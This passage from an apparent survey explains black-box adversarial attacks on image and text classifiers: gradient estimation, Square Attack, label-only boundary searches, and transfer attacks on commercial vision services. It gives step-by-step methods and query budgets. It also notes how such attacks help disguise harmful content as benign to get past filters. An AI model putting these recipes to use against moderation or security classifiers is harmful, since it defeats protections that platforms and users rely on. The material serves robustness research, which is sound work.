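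Ilyas and colleagues used even rougher gradient estimates. Their targeted attack on Inception v3 used 50 queries per estimate to sample 25 directions, giving an expected cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient. The attack took a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps.

Ilyas and colleagues needed another method for services that show only the top few scores. Their attack starts from a picture of the wanted class, so its score is visible from the beginning. It then alternates between moving the picture closer to the image the attacker wants misclassified and raising the wanted score, without letting the class drop off the list. They used this on Google Cloud Vision, starting from a photograph of a dog and ending with a picture of skiers that the service labelled "dog" with 91% confidence. Every pixel value in that picture was within 0.1 of the original photograph of skiers. This single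 demonstration is evidence that the attack could work on a commercial service, but they did not report how many queries it took.

### What the attacker knows before asking

*Prior Convictions* proves that NES comes close to the best possible gradient estimate if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. But an attacker does know that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient values and that the gradient changes little from one step to the next. Along the path of an NES attack, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

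The attacker can treat each block of pixels as a single value. Blocks of 7 by 7 reduce 150,528 values to 3,072, and 100 random directions then give an estimate whose cosine with the block-averaged gradient is 0.18. Without blocks, the same number of directions gives a cosine of 0.026 with the true gradient. The block estimate's cosine with the true gradient is 0.18 times the cosine between the block-averaged and true gradients, so blocks of this size improve the estimate whenever the cosine between those two gradients is above one seventh.

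The attack uses the second fact by keeping a running estimate of the gradient and correcting it with each new measurement, instead of starting over at every step. *Prior Convictions* calls the combined method Bandits. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3 under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, with at most 10,000 queries per image, NES failed on 22.2% of images and Bandits failed on 4.6%. On the images where NES succeeded, NES averaged 1,735 queries and Bandits averaged 703.

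Newer attacks make more use of earlier queries. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) fits their results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the loss and its gradient at new points and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The attack makes five queries where they should most reduce uncertainty about the gradient, then takes up to 30 steps in whichever direction has the largest predicted drop in loss. It fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier after 341 queries on average, compared with 3,222 for random guessing. The perturbation limit was 0.2, more than six times the usual 0.031, and the images were tiny, so the result is weak evidence about full-sized photographs.

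### Square Attack, which estimates no gradient

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, dropped the gradient altogether. Their attack makes a random change, checks whether it helped, and keeps it if so. The measure is the margin, the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other, and the attack has succeeded when the margin falls below zero. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\epsilon$ and a budget of 10,000 queries, it works as follows:

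1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour up or down by $\epsilon$ at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose at random whether the whole square should lie $\epsilon$ above the original picture or $\epsilon$ below it.
3. Query the model with the new picture. If the margin is smaller than the best so far, keep the square. Otherwise, discard it.
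4. Repeat with smaller squares as the attack goes on. They cover 5% of the image at first, and the attack halves this share after 10 queries, again after 50, and so on, eight times in all. On an image 224 pixels wide, the side of the square shrinks from 50 pixels to 3.

Every pixel's change stays at the perturbation limit, except where that would take its value below black or above white, because successful perturbations tend to end up at the limit. The squares suit convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, because a square completely covers more filter positions than any other shape with the same number of changed pixels.

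Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, with a limit of 0.05. Squares of uniform colour took 73 queries on average, squares with random signs inside took 153, and the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, took 401. Starting with random noise instead of stripes raised the average from 73 to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

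Square Attack does not depend on the model having useful gradients, which makes it valuable for testing defences. It is the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against $\ell_\infty$ changes, and its gradients were misleading for PGD under an $\ell_2$ limit. With that limit set to 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 36.0%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

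Square Attack needs scores to check whether the margin fell. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence that alters those scores, reports that strong score-based attacks need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands.

### From hundreds of thousands of queries to a few hundred

The table sets these attacks beside more recent results. All the models in it classify everyday photographs.

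| Attack | Model and goal | Perturbation limit | Success | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO, 2017 (Chen and colleagues) | Inception v3, any wrong class | none; average $\ell_2$ change 1.199 | 88.9% | up to 384,000 |
| NES, 2018 (Ilyas and colleagues) | Inception v3, chosen class | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 99.2% | median 11,550 |
| Bandits, 2018, rerun by Andriushchenko and colleagues | Inception v3, any wrong class | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 96.6% | median 218, mean 957 |
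| Square Attack, 2019 (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | Inception v3, any wrong class | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 99.7% | median 24, mean 197 |
| Square Attack, rerun in 2026 | ViT-B/16, any wrong class | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 99.9% | median 102, mean 204 |

The 2026 figures come from *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026). ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which cuts the image into patches instead of sliding small filters over it. The opening stripes help less there, which fits the higher median, but the mean is about the same as on Inception v3.

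The steep fall in the table overstates the progress somewhat, because getting a model to output a chosen class is harder than getting any wrong class, and ZOO was also designed to keep its changes small. The later flattening is easier to trust, since the last two rows describe the same task on different models. Krone and colleagues' attack trains a very small network on the answers received so far and uses it to improve the next perturbation. It cut the median on ViT-B/16 by 22.5% compared with the best earlier attack, which is useful but far smaller than the gains of 2017 to 2019.

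Some attacks still use random directions when small changes matter more than speed. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compares a random-direction method with Square Attack on 100 images from each of three datasets. Square Attack fooled the model on every image. The random-direction method made much smaller changes but failed more often on the photographs.

Other recent attacks allow visible changes. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) draws thin rectangles of any colour that cover roughly 1% or 2% of the picture, and keeps those that lower the model's confidence. At the 2% setting and with up to 10,000 queries, this fooled ViT-B/16 on 95.2% of images. Its average of 1,131 queries isn't directly comparable with Square Attack's 204, because the two attacks limit image changes in different ways and the averages count different things.

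### Counting the attacks that fail

*Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines an attack on an image as failed when it uses up its query budget without finding an adversarial example. Most papers leave these failures out of the mean number of queries. An attack that fails on every difficult image therefore gets a low mean, while a better attack gets a higher one because its queries on those images are counted.

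Andriushchenko and colleagues compared attacks on Inception v3 with an $\ell_2$ limit of 5. Counting only the images each attack succeeded on, an older attack called SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on only 7.1%. On the images where all the attacks in the comparison succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

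The effect can be larger when the query budget is small. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) allowed 100 queries per image. Against one classifier, CGAttack succeeded on 22.19% of images with a mean of 16.08 queries, and its successor, MCGAttack, succeeded on 49.39% with a mean of 29.96. CGAttack looks almost twice as efficient because these means include only successful attacks. If each failure counts as the 100 queries it used, the means become 81.4 for CGAttack and 65.4 for MCGAttack, making MCGAttack the more efficient attack.

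Gupta and colleagues count each failure as the full query budget. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) reports two means for an attack that failed on 1.2% of images, 226.8 queries without the failures and 344.1 with each failure counted as 10,000. Including failures is fairer, but it makes the mean depend on the budget. When Gupta and colleagues raised theirs from 5,000 to 10,000 queries for the attack on ViT-B/16, success rose from 93.4% to 95.2%, yet the mean also rose, from 851 to 1,131, because each remaining failure counted as twice as many queries.

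A curve of success against queries avoids the choice. If $T_i$ is the number of queries that the attack needs on image $i$ (infinite if it never succeeds), the curve shows, for each budget $n$, the share of the $N$ images that it has fooled by then:

$$S(n) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : T_i \le n\,\}$$

Failures stay visible as the gap between the curve and 100%. The mean with failures counted at a budget $Q$ is the area of that gap up to $Q$:

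$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\min(T_i, Q) = \sum_{n=0}^{Q-1}\big(1-S(n)\big)$$

So the mean for any budget the curve covers can be calculated from the curve, but the curve can't be reconstructed from a mean. Two curves can also cross, because one attack may fool the easy images quickly and then stall while another starts slowly but eventually fools more images. The better choice then depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Square Attack needed a median of only one query on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, so the opening stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of the images.

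## How can an attack work when the model returns only a label?

Square Attack keeps a change if the margin falls, but an attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether it fell. The four-weight filter returns "block" for the picture (0.5, 0.6) and for every other picture within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.083. The label changes only at the decision boundary, so its slope is zero everywhere else. Comparing two nearby queries gives the attacker information only if they fall on opposite sides of the boundary.

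### Starting from the wrong side

Label-only attacks therefore begin with a picture that the model already gets wrong, however little it resembles the original, and work back towards the original:

1. Find a starting picture. Random noise usually works for an untargeted attack, and a targeted attack can use any photograph of the wanted class.
2. Search the straight line between the starting picture and the original for the point where the label changes.
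3. Use queries near that point to find a direction in which the boundary is closer to the original.
4. Move that way, search for the boundary again, and repeat until the change is within the perturbation limit or the queries run out.

The search in step 2 is bisection. Suppose the attacker of the filter starts by turning the first pixel black, which gives (0, 0.6) and the label "allow". Halfway back to the original, at 0.25, the label is still "allow", so the boundary lies between 0.25 and 0.5. At 0.375 the label is "allow" again, and at 0.4375 it is "block". Each query halves the interval, so ten queries shrink it from 0.5 to about 0.0005 around the true boundary at 0.4.

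Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, note that no other search by comparison needs fewer queries on average, if the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere on the line and every query costs the same. (About half the queries in such attacks return the original label, which matters if the target punishes them.)

Bisection has now found a change of size 0.1, but it doesn't show that a change of 0.083 would be enough if the attacker also brightened the second pixel. The attacker has to find that out in step 3, where the attacks differ most.

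### Boundary Attack: a random walk

The first label-only attack to work on large image classifiers was Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. It tries random steps instead of estimating a direction. From an image the model misclassifies, it takes a small random step that keeps the distance to the original the same, then a smaller step towards the original. It then queries the model, which reveals only whether the new image is still misclassified. If it is, the attack continues from there. Otherwise, it goes back and tries another random step.

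The attack adjusts its step sizes as it goes. Close to a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should leave the input misclassified. If far fewer do, the boundary curves noticeably over the length of a step, so the attack shortens its steps. If half or more do, it lengthens them.

Boundary Attack eventually finds very small changes. On ResNet-50, its median change was smaller than that of the Carlini-Wagner attack. But it took an average of 1.2 million queries per image, while Carlini-Wagner took 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. Those runs continued until the attack could make no more progress, and Brendel and colleagues point out that finding a change too small to see takes far fewer queries. Salmani and colleagues say that reliably finding minimal changes to large photographs takes over 100,000 queries.

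Gradient masking that only scales up the logits doesn't hinder a label-only attack, because every label stays the same. Brendel and colleagues confirmed this for defensive distillation. On MNIST, their Boundary Attack needed only slightly larger image changes to fool a distilled model than to fool an undefended one.

### HopSkipJump: a direction from yes and no

When a step fails, Boundary Attack discards the answer, even though a failure also shows on which side of the boundary the new picture lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both kinds of answer. From a point $x_t$ on the boundary, their attack takes a tiny step of length $\delta$ in each of $B$ random directions $u_b$. It records $\phi = 1$ if the model gets the resulting picture wrong and $\phi = -1$ if it doesn't, and computes

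$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

On the filter, a step from (0.4, 0.6) along (1, 1) gives "block", so the attacker counts it as (−1, −1). A step along (1, −1) also gives "block" and counts as (−1, 1). The average is (−1, 0), which leaves out the second pixel. With scores, the same two directions gave the exact gradient, because the attacker could see that the slope along one was five times the slope along the other. Labels hide that difference, but testing more directions improves the estimate. If the attacker adds (1, 0) and (0, 1) and scales all four directions to length 1, the cosine between the estimate and the true direction is 0.98. A step of length 0.1 along the estimate, followed by another bisection towards the original, reduces the change from 0.1 to 0.090.

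Losing the sizes of the slopes makes the gradient estimate only a little less accurate in high dimensions. For $B$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, with $B$ much smaller than $d$, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about $\sqrt{2B/(\pi d)}$ with labels at the boundary and $\sqrt{B/d}$ with scores. For 100 directions and 150,528 input values, the cosine is 0.021 with labels, about 80% of the 0.026 with scores. Most of the extra queries in a label-only attack are spent reaching the boundary and staying there.

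The estimator works only very close to the boundary. In 150,528 dimensions, a random step of length $\delta$ runs almost parallel to the boundary and moves only about $\delta/\sqrt{d}$, or $\delta/388$, towards or away from it. If $x_t$ is much further from the boundary than that, every query returns the same label, and $\hat v$ is just an average of random directions.

HopSkipJump therefore chooses the step $\delta$ and the precision of the bisection together. If $D$ is the length of the line it bisects, the $\ell_2$ version sets $\delta = D/d$ and stops when the interval shrinks to $D/d^{3/2}$, which equals $\delta/\sqrt{d}$. For a full-sized photograph, the bisection takes 26 queries instead of ten.

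Even then the answers seldom split evenly, so the attack subtracts their average from each one before adding them up. If 80 of 100 queries return 1 and 20 return −1, the average is 0.6, so the answers count as 0.4 and −1.6. The rarer answer gets more weight, which reduces the noise in the estimate. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the expected estimate points along the true gradient as $\delta$ shrinks to zero, if the starting point is on the boundary and the gradient changes smoothly around it.

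### Sign-OPT and RayS: comparing distances

Another way to get a number out of labels is to measure how far away the boundary is. For a direction $v$, let $g(v)$ be the shortest distance the attacker must go from the original before the label changes:

$$g(v) = \min\{r>0 : F(x+rv)\neq y\}$$

Here $F$ is the model's label and $y$ is the correct label. The attacker can measure $g$ by bisection and looks for the direction that makes it smallest. The OPT attack did this by estimating the slopes of $g$, which takes many queries because each value of $g$ requires a full bisection.

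Its successor, Sign-OPT, only has to determine whether a slightly different direction has a smaller $g$, which one query can show. On the filter, $g$ is 0.1 for the direction (−1, 0). To test the direction (−0.96, 0.28), the attacker sends the picture at distance 0.1 along it, (0.404, 0.628). The filter returns "allow", so the boundary must be closer in the new direction. Sign-OPT typically tests 200 random variations, adds up those that make $g$ larger, subtracts those that make it smaller, and moves $v$ opposite to the total. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this account of Sign-OPT.

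RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020) is designed for $\ell_\infty$ limits. Like Square Attack, it changes every value by the same amount, up or down, so it searches only directions in which every entry is 1 or −1. It starts with all ones, which brightens the whole picture. It then flips the signs of one half of the entries, then the other half, then each quarter, each eighth and so on, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. A query shows whether the model mislabels the picture at a given distance in the flipped direction, and bisection finds the new distance to the boundary.

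On the filter, brightening both pixels never changes the label. Flipping the first sign gives the direction (−1, 1), along which the boundary is 0.06 away, the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that alters the label. A full-sized photograph has far too many sign patterns to try. Flipping the signs of large blocks of pixels first exploits the similarity between neighbouring pixels' gradients, as Bandits does.

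RayS also proved useful for testing defences. Several defended models that were claimed to have record robustness were up to 28 percentage points less accurate under RayS than under PGD.

### From a million queries to a few dozen

HopSkipJump needs far fewer queries than Boundary Attack. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries, it fooled the model on about 70% of images without changing any pixel value by more than 8/255. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well. In untargeted attacks on photographs, the median $\ell_2$ change after 5,000 queries was 2.30 for HopSkipJump, 13.91 for OPT and 31.95 for Boundary Attack.

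The table follows untargeted attacks on one type of classifier, ResNet-50, trained on everyday photographs.

| Attack | Perturbation limit | Success | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, 2017 (Brendel and colleagues) | none; minimises the $\ell_2$ change | ran until it stopped improving | mean 1,200,000 |
| HopSkipJump, 2019 (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright) | $\ell_\infty$, 0.063 | about 50% | up to 1,000 |
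| RayS, rerun in 2026 by Liu and colleagues | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 89.5% | up to 1,000 |
| DPAttack, 2026 (Liu and colleagues) | $\ell_\infty$, 0.05 | 97.5% | up to 1,000 |

Part of the drop from the first row comes from the easier goal, since an attack with a fixed limit can stop as soon as its change is within that limit. The papers also conflict. Liu and colleagues also reran HopSkipJump, and report that it succeeded on only 21% of images with 5,000 queries and a limit of 0.05. The original paper gives a median $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so well over half of its images were within the limit. The use of different images can hardly explain such a gap. The rerun may have used the version of HopSkipJump that minimises $\ell_2$ changes. Whatever the reason, its figures are a poor guide to how good HopSkipJump is.

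### An attack with theorems

DPAttack keeps RayS's search over signs but changes where the search starts and which signs it flips together. RayS starts from the all-ones direction, which is a poor choice because the median distance to the boundary along it was 0.533, more than half the range from black to white. DPAttack instead splits the original picture into small blocks, as JPEG compression does, and measures how much each spatial frequency varies from block to block. It then generates random noise with the same mix of frequencies and uses the noise's signs as its starting direction. Choosing the start this way requires no queries and reduces the median distance to 0.069.

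The resulting pattern contains runs of the same sign. DPAttack flips whole runs, whereas RayS's fixed halves and quarters would split them. DPAttack also compares two candidate flips at the same distance, so it doesn't have to measure each distance exactly. It takes this technique from ADBA, a 2025 attack.

Liu and colleagues prove two main results about this design:

- The starting signs agree with the signs of the true gradient more often than chance, on average. The proof models the gradient as a random signal whose strong frequencies tend to be those that vary most in the picture, and assumes that the real gradient doesn't differ too much from this model.
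- After any number of queries, the expected share of correct signs is at least as high with runs as with RayS's fixed blocks. This assumes that the true signs come in coherent blocks and that the start is slightly better than chance.

Both results concern the average quality of the direction and don't guarantee that the label will change within a given number of queries. The assumptions are plausible for photographs but hard to check on a model that returns only labels. Another of their theorems shows how loose such guarantees can be. For a CIFAR-10 image, it requires about 15 trillion random sign patterns to guarantee a 50% chance that at least one has a cosine of 0.1 or more with the gradient.

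The measured gains are better evidence. On 200 photographs with a limit of 0.05, DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 66% within 100 queries, and RayS fooled it on 25%. Within 5,000 queries both attacks succeeded on every photograph, so their averages are directly comparable. DPAttack took a mean of 180 queries and a median of 39, while RayS took a mean of 522 and a median of 263. DPAttack's advantage was larger on a CLIP model, which matches images to text descriptions. Within 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 78.5% of images and RayS on 51%.

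DPAttack's new start and new search depend on each other. On a vision transformer with 500 queries, ADBA's search succeeded on 75.5% of images from the all-ones start and on 77% from DPAttack's start. Using DPAttack's search as well raised the success rate to 85.5%.

The gap between labels and scores also seems much smaller in these figures than in *Random Logit Scaling*. DPAttack needed 180 queries on average, compared with 73 for Square Attack on a ResNet-50 with the same limit. The tests used different images, but an untargeted attacker now seems to need two or three times as many queries when the scores are hidden.

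### When the input is text

Bisection relies on there being a picture halfway between any two pictures, and nothing lies halfway between the words "good" and "decent". The smallest possible change to a sentence is one word, so the perturbation limit becomes a share of words. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, count an attack on a text classifier as successful only if it meets four conditions:

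$$f(X')\neq y,\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1(w_i\neq w_i')\le\rho,\quad \text{Sim}(X,X')\ge\tau,\quad Q\le B$$

The model must give the altered text a wrong label, at most a share $\rho$ of the $n$ words may differ from the original, the meaning must stay similar enough by an automatic measure, and the number of queries $Q$ must stay within the budget $B$. Unlike with images, length matters, because one substitution changes a larger share of a short text. In one dataset, the average text has eight words, so one substitution changes 12.5% of it. In another, the average is 133 words, and one substitution changes less than 1%.

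An attack on text can start from a wrong answer and work back toward the original input. SSPAttack first replaces words with synonyms until the label changes. It then restores each original word if the label stays wrong without the replacement, so one query shows whether a given substitution is necessary. Other methods search for a direction among word vectors, which allow smaller steps than whole-word changes, and then convert the result back to words. TextHacker keeps a table of estimates of how much each word matters and updates it from the history of edits and label changes.

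These methods search in different ways, so they succeed on different texts. *OASIS* therefore runs three of seven attacks in a fixed order on a shared query budget. If one attack fails, the next starts again from the original text. The order matters because an early attack can use up the queries that a later one needs. An evolutionary search on a local model picks one of the 210 possible sequences for use on other models. Chen, Xiao and Liang report that *OASIS* beats strong single attacks across several datasets and classifiers.

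### Where label-only attacks do badly

Targeted attacks still take many queries. They start from a photograph of the target class, which is usually far from the original, and must stay within that class as they move toward the original. After 20,000 queries on photographs, HopSkipJump's median $\ell_2$ change was 10.95 for targeted attacks and 0.84 for untargeted ones. Its median $\ell_\infty$ change for targeted attacks was 0.091, so more than half of the results would have exceeded a limit of 0.05. An unlucky starting photograph can also trap the attack in a region with no short route to the original. DPAttack's frequency mix doesn't help targeted attacks, because it reflects what models are sensitive to in general and carries little information about any particular class.

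Even without a target class, an attacker needs many more queries to keep the $\ell_\infty$ change within 0.01 than within 0.05. In HopSkipJump's untargeted attacks on photographs, the median change was 0.057 after 1,000 queries, 0.017 after 5,000 and 0.007 after 20,000.

Adversarially trained models also resist these attacks, mainly for reasons other than the missing scores. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues with changes limited to 0.3. HopSkipJump succeeded on 11% of images with 50,000 queries, and a white-box attack similar to PGD, which had full access to the model, succeeded on only 7.4%. This suggests that few harmful changes of that size exist. On an adversarially trained classifier of photographs, RayS succeeded on 44.5% of images with 1,000 queries and the newer DPAttack on 48.5%, so DPAttack's advantage had almost disappeared.

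Random wrong labels harm bisection most. A single one makes the attacker discard the half of the line that contains the boundary, and later queries never return to it. If the four-weight filter gave the wrong label on one query in ten, a ten-query bisection would include at least one wrong answer 65% of the time. HopSkipJump's direction estimate is much less sensitive to wrong labels because it averages many answers. The same error rate would shorten the expected estimate by a fifth without changing its direction.

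Chen, Jordan and Wainwright had this problem with a defence that takes a majority vote over random points around the input. HopSkipJump was unstable until they stopped the bisection much earlier. It then fooled the defended MNIST model on 82% of images with 2,000 queries and a perturbation limit of 0.3. They suggest that a separate "unknown" label for uncertain inputs might be a greater obstacle, since it would widen the boundary the attack has to locate.

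## Can an attack built on one model work on another?

A transfer attack can fool a classifier with a single query, while label-only attacks often need hundreds or thousands of queries per image. The attacker searches for an adversarial example on their own surrogate model, using its gradients and as many passes as they like, and then sends the result to the target.

Suppose someone wants to get the picture (0.5, 0.6) past the four-weight filter, which blocks a picture when $3x_1 > 2x_2$. They can't query it, but they have trained their own filter, a surrogate, that blocks when $4x_1 > 3x_2$. Following the surrogate's gradient, they darken the first pixel and brighten the second, which is also the right direction for the target. Changing each pixel by 0.03 gets the picture past the surrogate, but the target still blocks the result, (0.47, 0.63). Changing each by 0.07 gets it past both. If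 the surrogate had instead learned to block anything bright, the attacker would have darkened both pixels, and the target would still have blocked the picture after a change of 0.07, at (0.43, 0.53).

The attacker needs a surrogate model whose gradient points in roughly the same direction as the target's, and should move the input well past the surrogate's decision boundary instead of stopping near it.

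### Why models share mistakes

If the attacker takes a step of $\ell_2$ length $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

$$\epsilon\,\|g\|_2\cos\theta$$

where $g$ is the target's own gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. Transfer should therefore work best when the gradients are aligned and the target's is large. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, summarise a 2019 study by Demontis and coauthors that found both effects. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, also found that their surrogates' gradients correlated with those of the targets.

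A surrogate's gradient can be useful even if it aligns only loosely with the target's. On a picture with 150,528 values, an attacker with score access needs about 1,500 random directions, or 3,000 queries, to estimate a gradient with a cosine of 0.1 to the target's true gradient. A surrogate whose gradient has the same cosine provides an equally good direction without querying the target.

The usual explanation for the alignment is that models trained on the same task learn to rely on the same input features, including some that people don't notice. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) split the MNIST digits into five sets with no pictures in common and trained a model on each. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models, which are close to linear, and at least 49% transferred between neural networks. Because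 the sets didn't overlap, the models can't have picked up the weakness by memorising the same pictures.

Examples made on one type of model also worked against other types. A decision tree, which has no gradient, misclassified 87% of the examples made on a logistic regression model. Neural networks did better, misclassifying at most 38% of the examples made on other types. These results fit the idea of shared features but don't prove it. The attacks also changed pixels by as much as 0.3, which is a lot even for a handwritten digit.

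### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

In 2016 an attacker often had no suitable surrogate to download. Papernot, Jha and colleagues showed how to train one using only the target's labels:

1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten pictures of each digit. They don't have to come from the data that trained the target.
2. Ask the target to label them, and train a surrogate on the answers.
3. For each picture $x$ in the set, use the surrogate's gradient to make a new one, $x + \lambda\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x F_y(x))$, where $F_y$ is the surrogate's output for the label $y$ that the target gave.
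4. Add the new pictures to the set and go back to step 2.

The third step places queries where the surrogate's output changes fastest, because a label there is likely to be informative. Surrogates learned nothing useful from queries of random noise. The set doubles every round, so 100 seed pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. In the second paper, Papernot and colleagues limited this growth with reservoir sampling, which draws a random sample of fixed size from a growing set.

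The researchers trained logistic regression surrogates for models hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries to each model. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the resulting adversarial examples, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. In the first paper, a neural network hosted by MetaMind, a deep-learning service of the time, had misclassified 84.24%. The researchers had set up all these models through their own accounts, so the results don't show that the companies' general vision products were equally vulnerable.

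Such a surrogate needs a decision boundary near the target's but doesn't have to be accurate, a lower standard than for a model copied for its own value. Even so, Suya and colleagues say this kind of surrogate training fails on complex image classification. Attackers now usually start from a ready-made public model instead.

### Keeping the attack from fitting one surrogate

An adversarial example can exploit quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share, much as a model can overfit its training data. Many improvements to transfer attacks work by averaging those quirks out. An ensemble attack averages gradients over several surrogates. Input variation averages over altered copies of the picture, for example resized or shifted ones. Momentum averages over time, by adding each new gradient to a decaying sum of the earlier ones. An attack can use all three together:

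$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L_k\big(T_k(x_t),\,y\big), \qquad m_{t+1} = \mu\,m_t + \frac{\bar g_t}{\|\bar g_t\|_1}$$

Here $L_k$ is the loss of surrogate $k$, $T_k$ is a random change to the picture, and $\mu$ sets how slowly the influence of old gradients fades. The attack then steps along the sign of $m_{t+1}$ instead of the sign of a single gradient.

If four surrogates each have a gradient of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the target's gradient, and their errors are unrelated, averaging the four gradients raises the similarity to about 0.2. Real surrogates share some of their errors, so the gain is smaller. Adding a fifth model much like the other four would barely help.

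Running the attack for longer can also help a lot. Suya and colleagues used surrogate models to build targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, an image classifier, and tested the images on it after every step. The attacks fooled the surrogates on every image within a few steps, but success on the target kept rising. One attack, which combined momentum with input variation, rose from under 20% success to nearly 80%, with most of the gain coming after the surrogates were fooled.

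More steps don't always make an attack work better on the target. Against an adversarially trained version of Inception v3, an untargeted attack did best after about ten steps and then got worse, even though the loss on the surrogate models kept rising. An attacker who can't query the target can't reliably tell whether more steps will help or hurt.

### When the surrogate doesn't match

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, measured what happens when the attacker guesses wrong about the target. DUMB stands for dataset sources, model architecture and the balance between classes, which may differ between the attacker's model and the target. They collected pictures from both Bing and Google for three two-class tasks (bikes or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women). On each set they trained three architectures, with the rarer class making up 50%, 40%, 30% or 20%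 of the pictures, which gave 24 models per task. They used each model as a surrogate to craft seven kinds of attack, and tested these on all 24.

Architecture mattered most to whether an attack transferred. Attacks did far better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, even if their data source and class balance differed. When the architectures differed, the attacks almost completely failed, even though they could change pixels by up to 0.3. The best of the seven attacks was the only one designed to transfer, and it makes changes that work even if the picture shifts slightly.

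How well attacks transferred also depended on the task. They transferred poorly between models that told bikes from motorbikes almost perfectly, but well between the less accurate models that told men from women.

When the target model was trained on four times as many pictures of one class as of the other, the best attack could disguise the rare class as the common one regardless of the class balance in the surrogate's training data, but disguising the common class as the rare one was extremely hard. This asymmetry helps attackers evade filters, because harmful content is usually the rare class and the attacker wants it to pass as the common one.

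The evidence on data sources is weaker. The main test compares Bing-trained surrogates attacking Google-trained models with the reverse. The surrogate and target have different data sources in both cases, so the test doesn't isolate how much using the wrong source weakens an attack.

These results look much worse for the attacker than those of Suya and colleagues, who report that nearly all their attacks approach 100% success in the easiest setting, an untargeted attack on an undefended model with a generous perturbation limit. The tasks probably explain part of the difference. An untargeted attack on a thousand-class classifier can succeed with any of 999 wrong answers, but a two-class model has only one, so every attack on it is in effect targeted. Most of the attacks Alecci and colleagues used also had no safeguard against overfitting to the surrogate. When Suya and colleagues halved the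 perturbation limit to 8/255, the success rate of some attacks fell below 60%.

### Four commercial services in 2022

Mao and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples transfer to image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, whose architecture and training data they didn't know. They applied 180 combinations of surrogate model and attack to the same 200 photographs and sent the resulting 36,000 adversarial examples to the services.

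These services return several labels, which differ from the surrogate's, so Mao and colleagues listed the acceptable labels for each class by hand. They counted an untargeted attack as successful if none of these labels appeared above a confidence threshold, and a targeted attack as successful if a label for the surrogate's wrong answer appeared. The table gives averages for surrogates of the ResNet family. Its last column comes from a separate test with random noise.

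| Service | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Untargeted success with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

Targeted attacks did better than untargeted ones on Alibaba's service, which was possible because a single answer can include both the right and wrong labels. Any success with targeted attacks was notable, because earlier laboratory work had found that they almost never transfer.

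For the noise test, Mao and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1, and tried new patterns until one fooled the surrogate. The noise beat the average attack on all four services, even though they used no gradients to make it. They take this as evidence that the $\ell_2$ size of a change matters more for transfer than its largest single value. The result also suggests that some of the other successes came from degrading the picture and had little to do with weaknesses shared by two models. The count of successes includes any photograph that a service would have misclassified without any change.

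The choice of attack made more difference than the choice of surrogate. The single-step fast gradient sign method did about 12 percentage points better than the Carlini-Wagner attack, which stops near the surrogate's decision boundary, and 7 points better than PGD. This seems to conflict with the gains Suya and colleagues got from extra steps, but their best attacks used averaging to avoid overfitting to the surrogate, and plain PGD doesn't.

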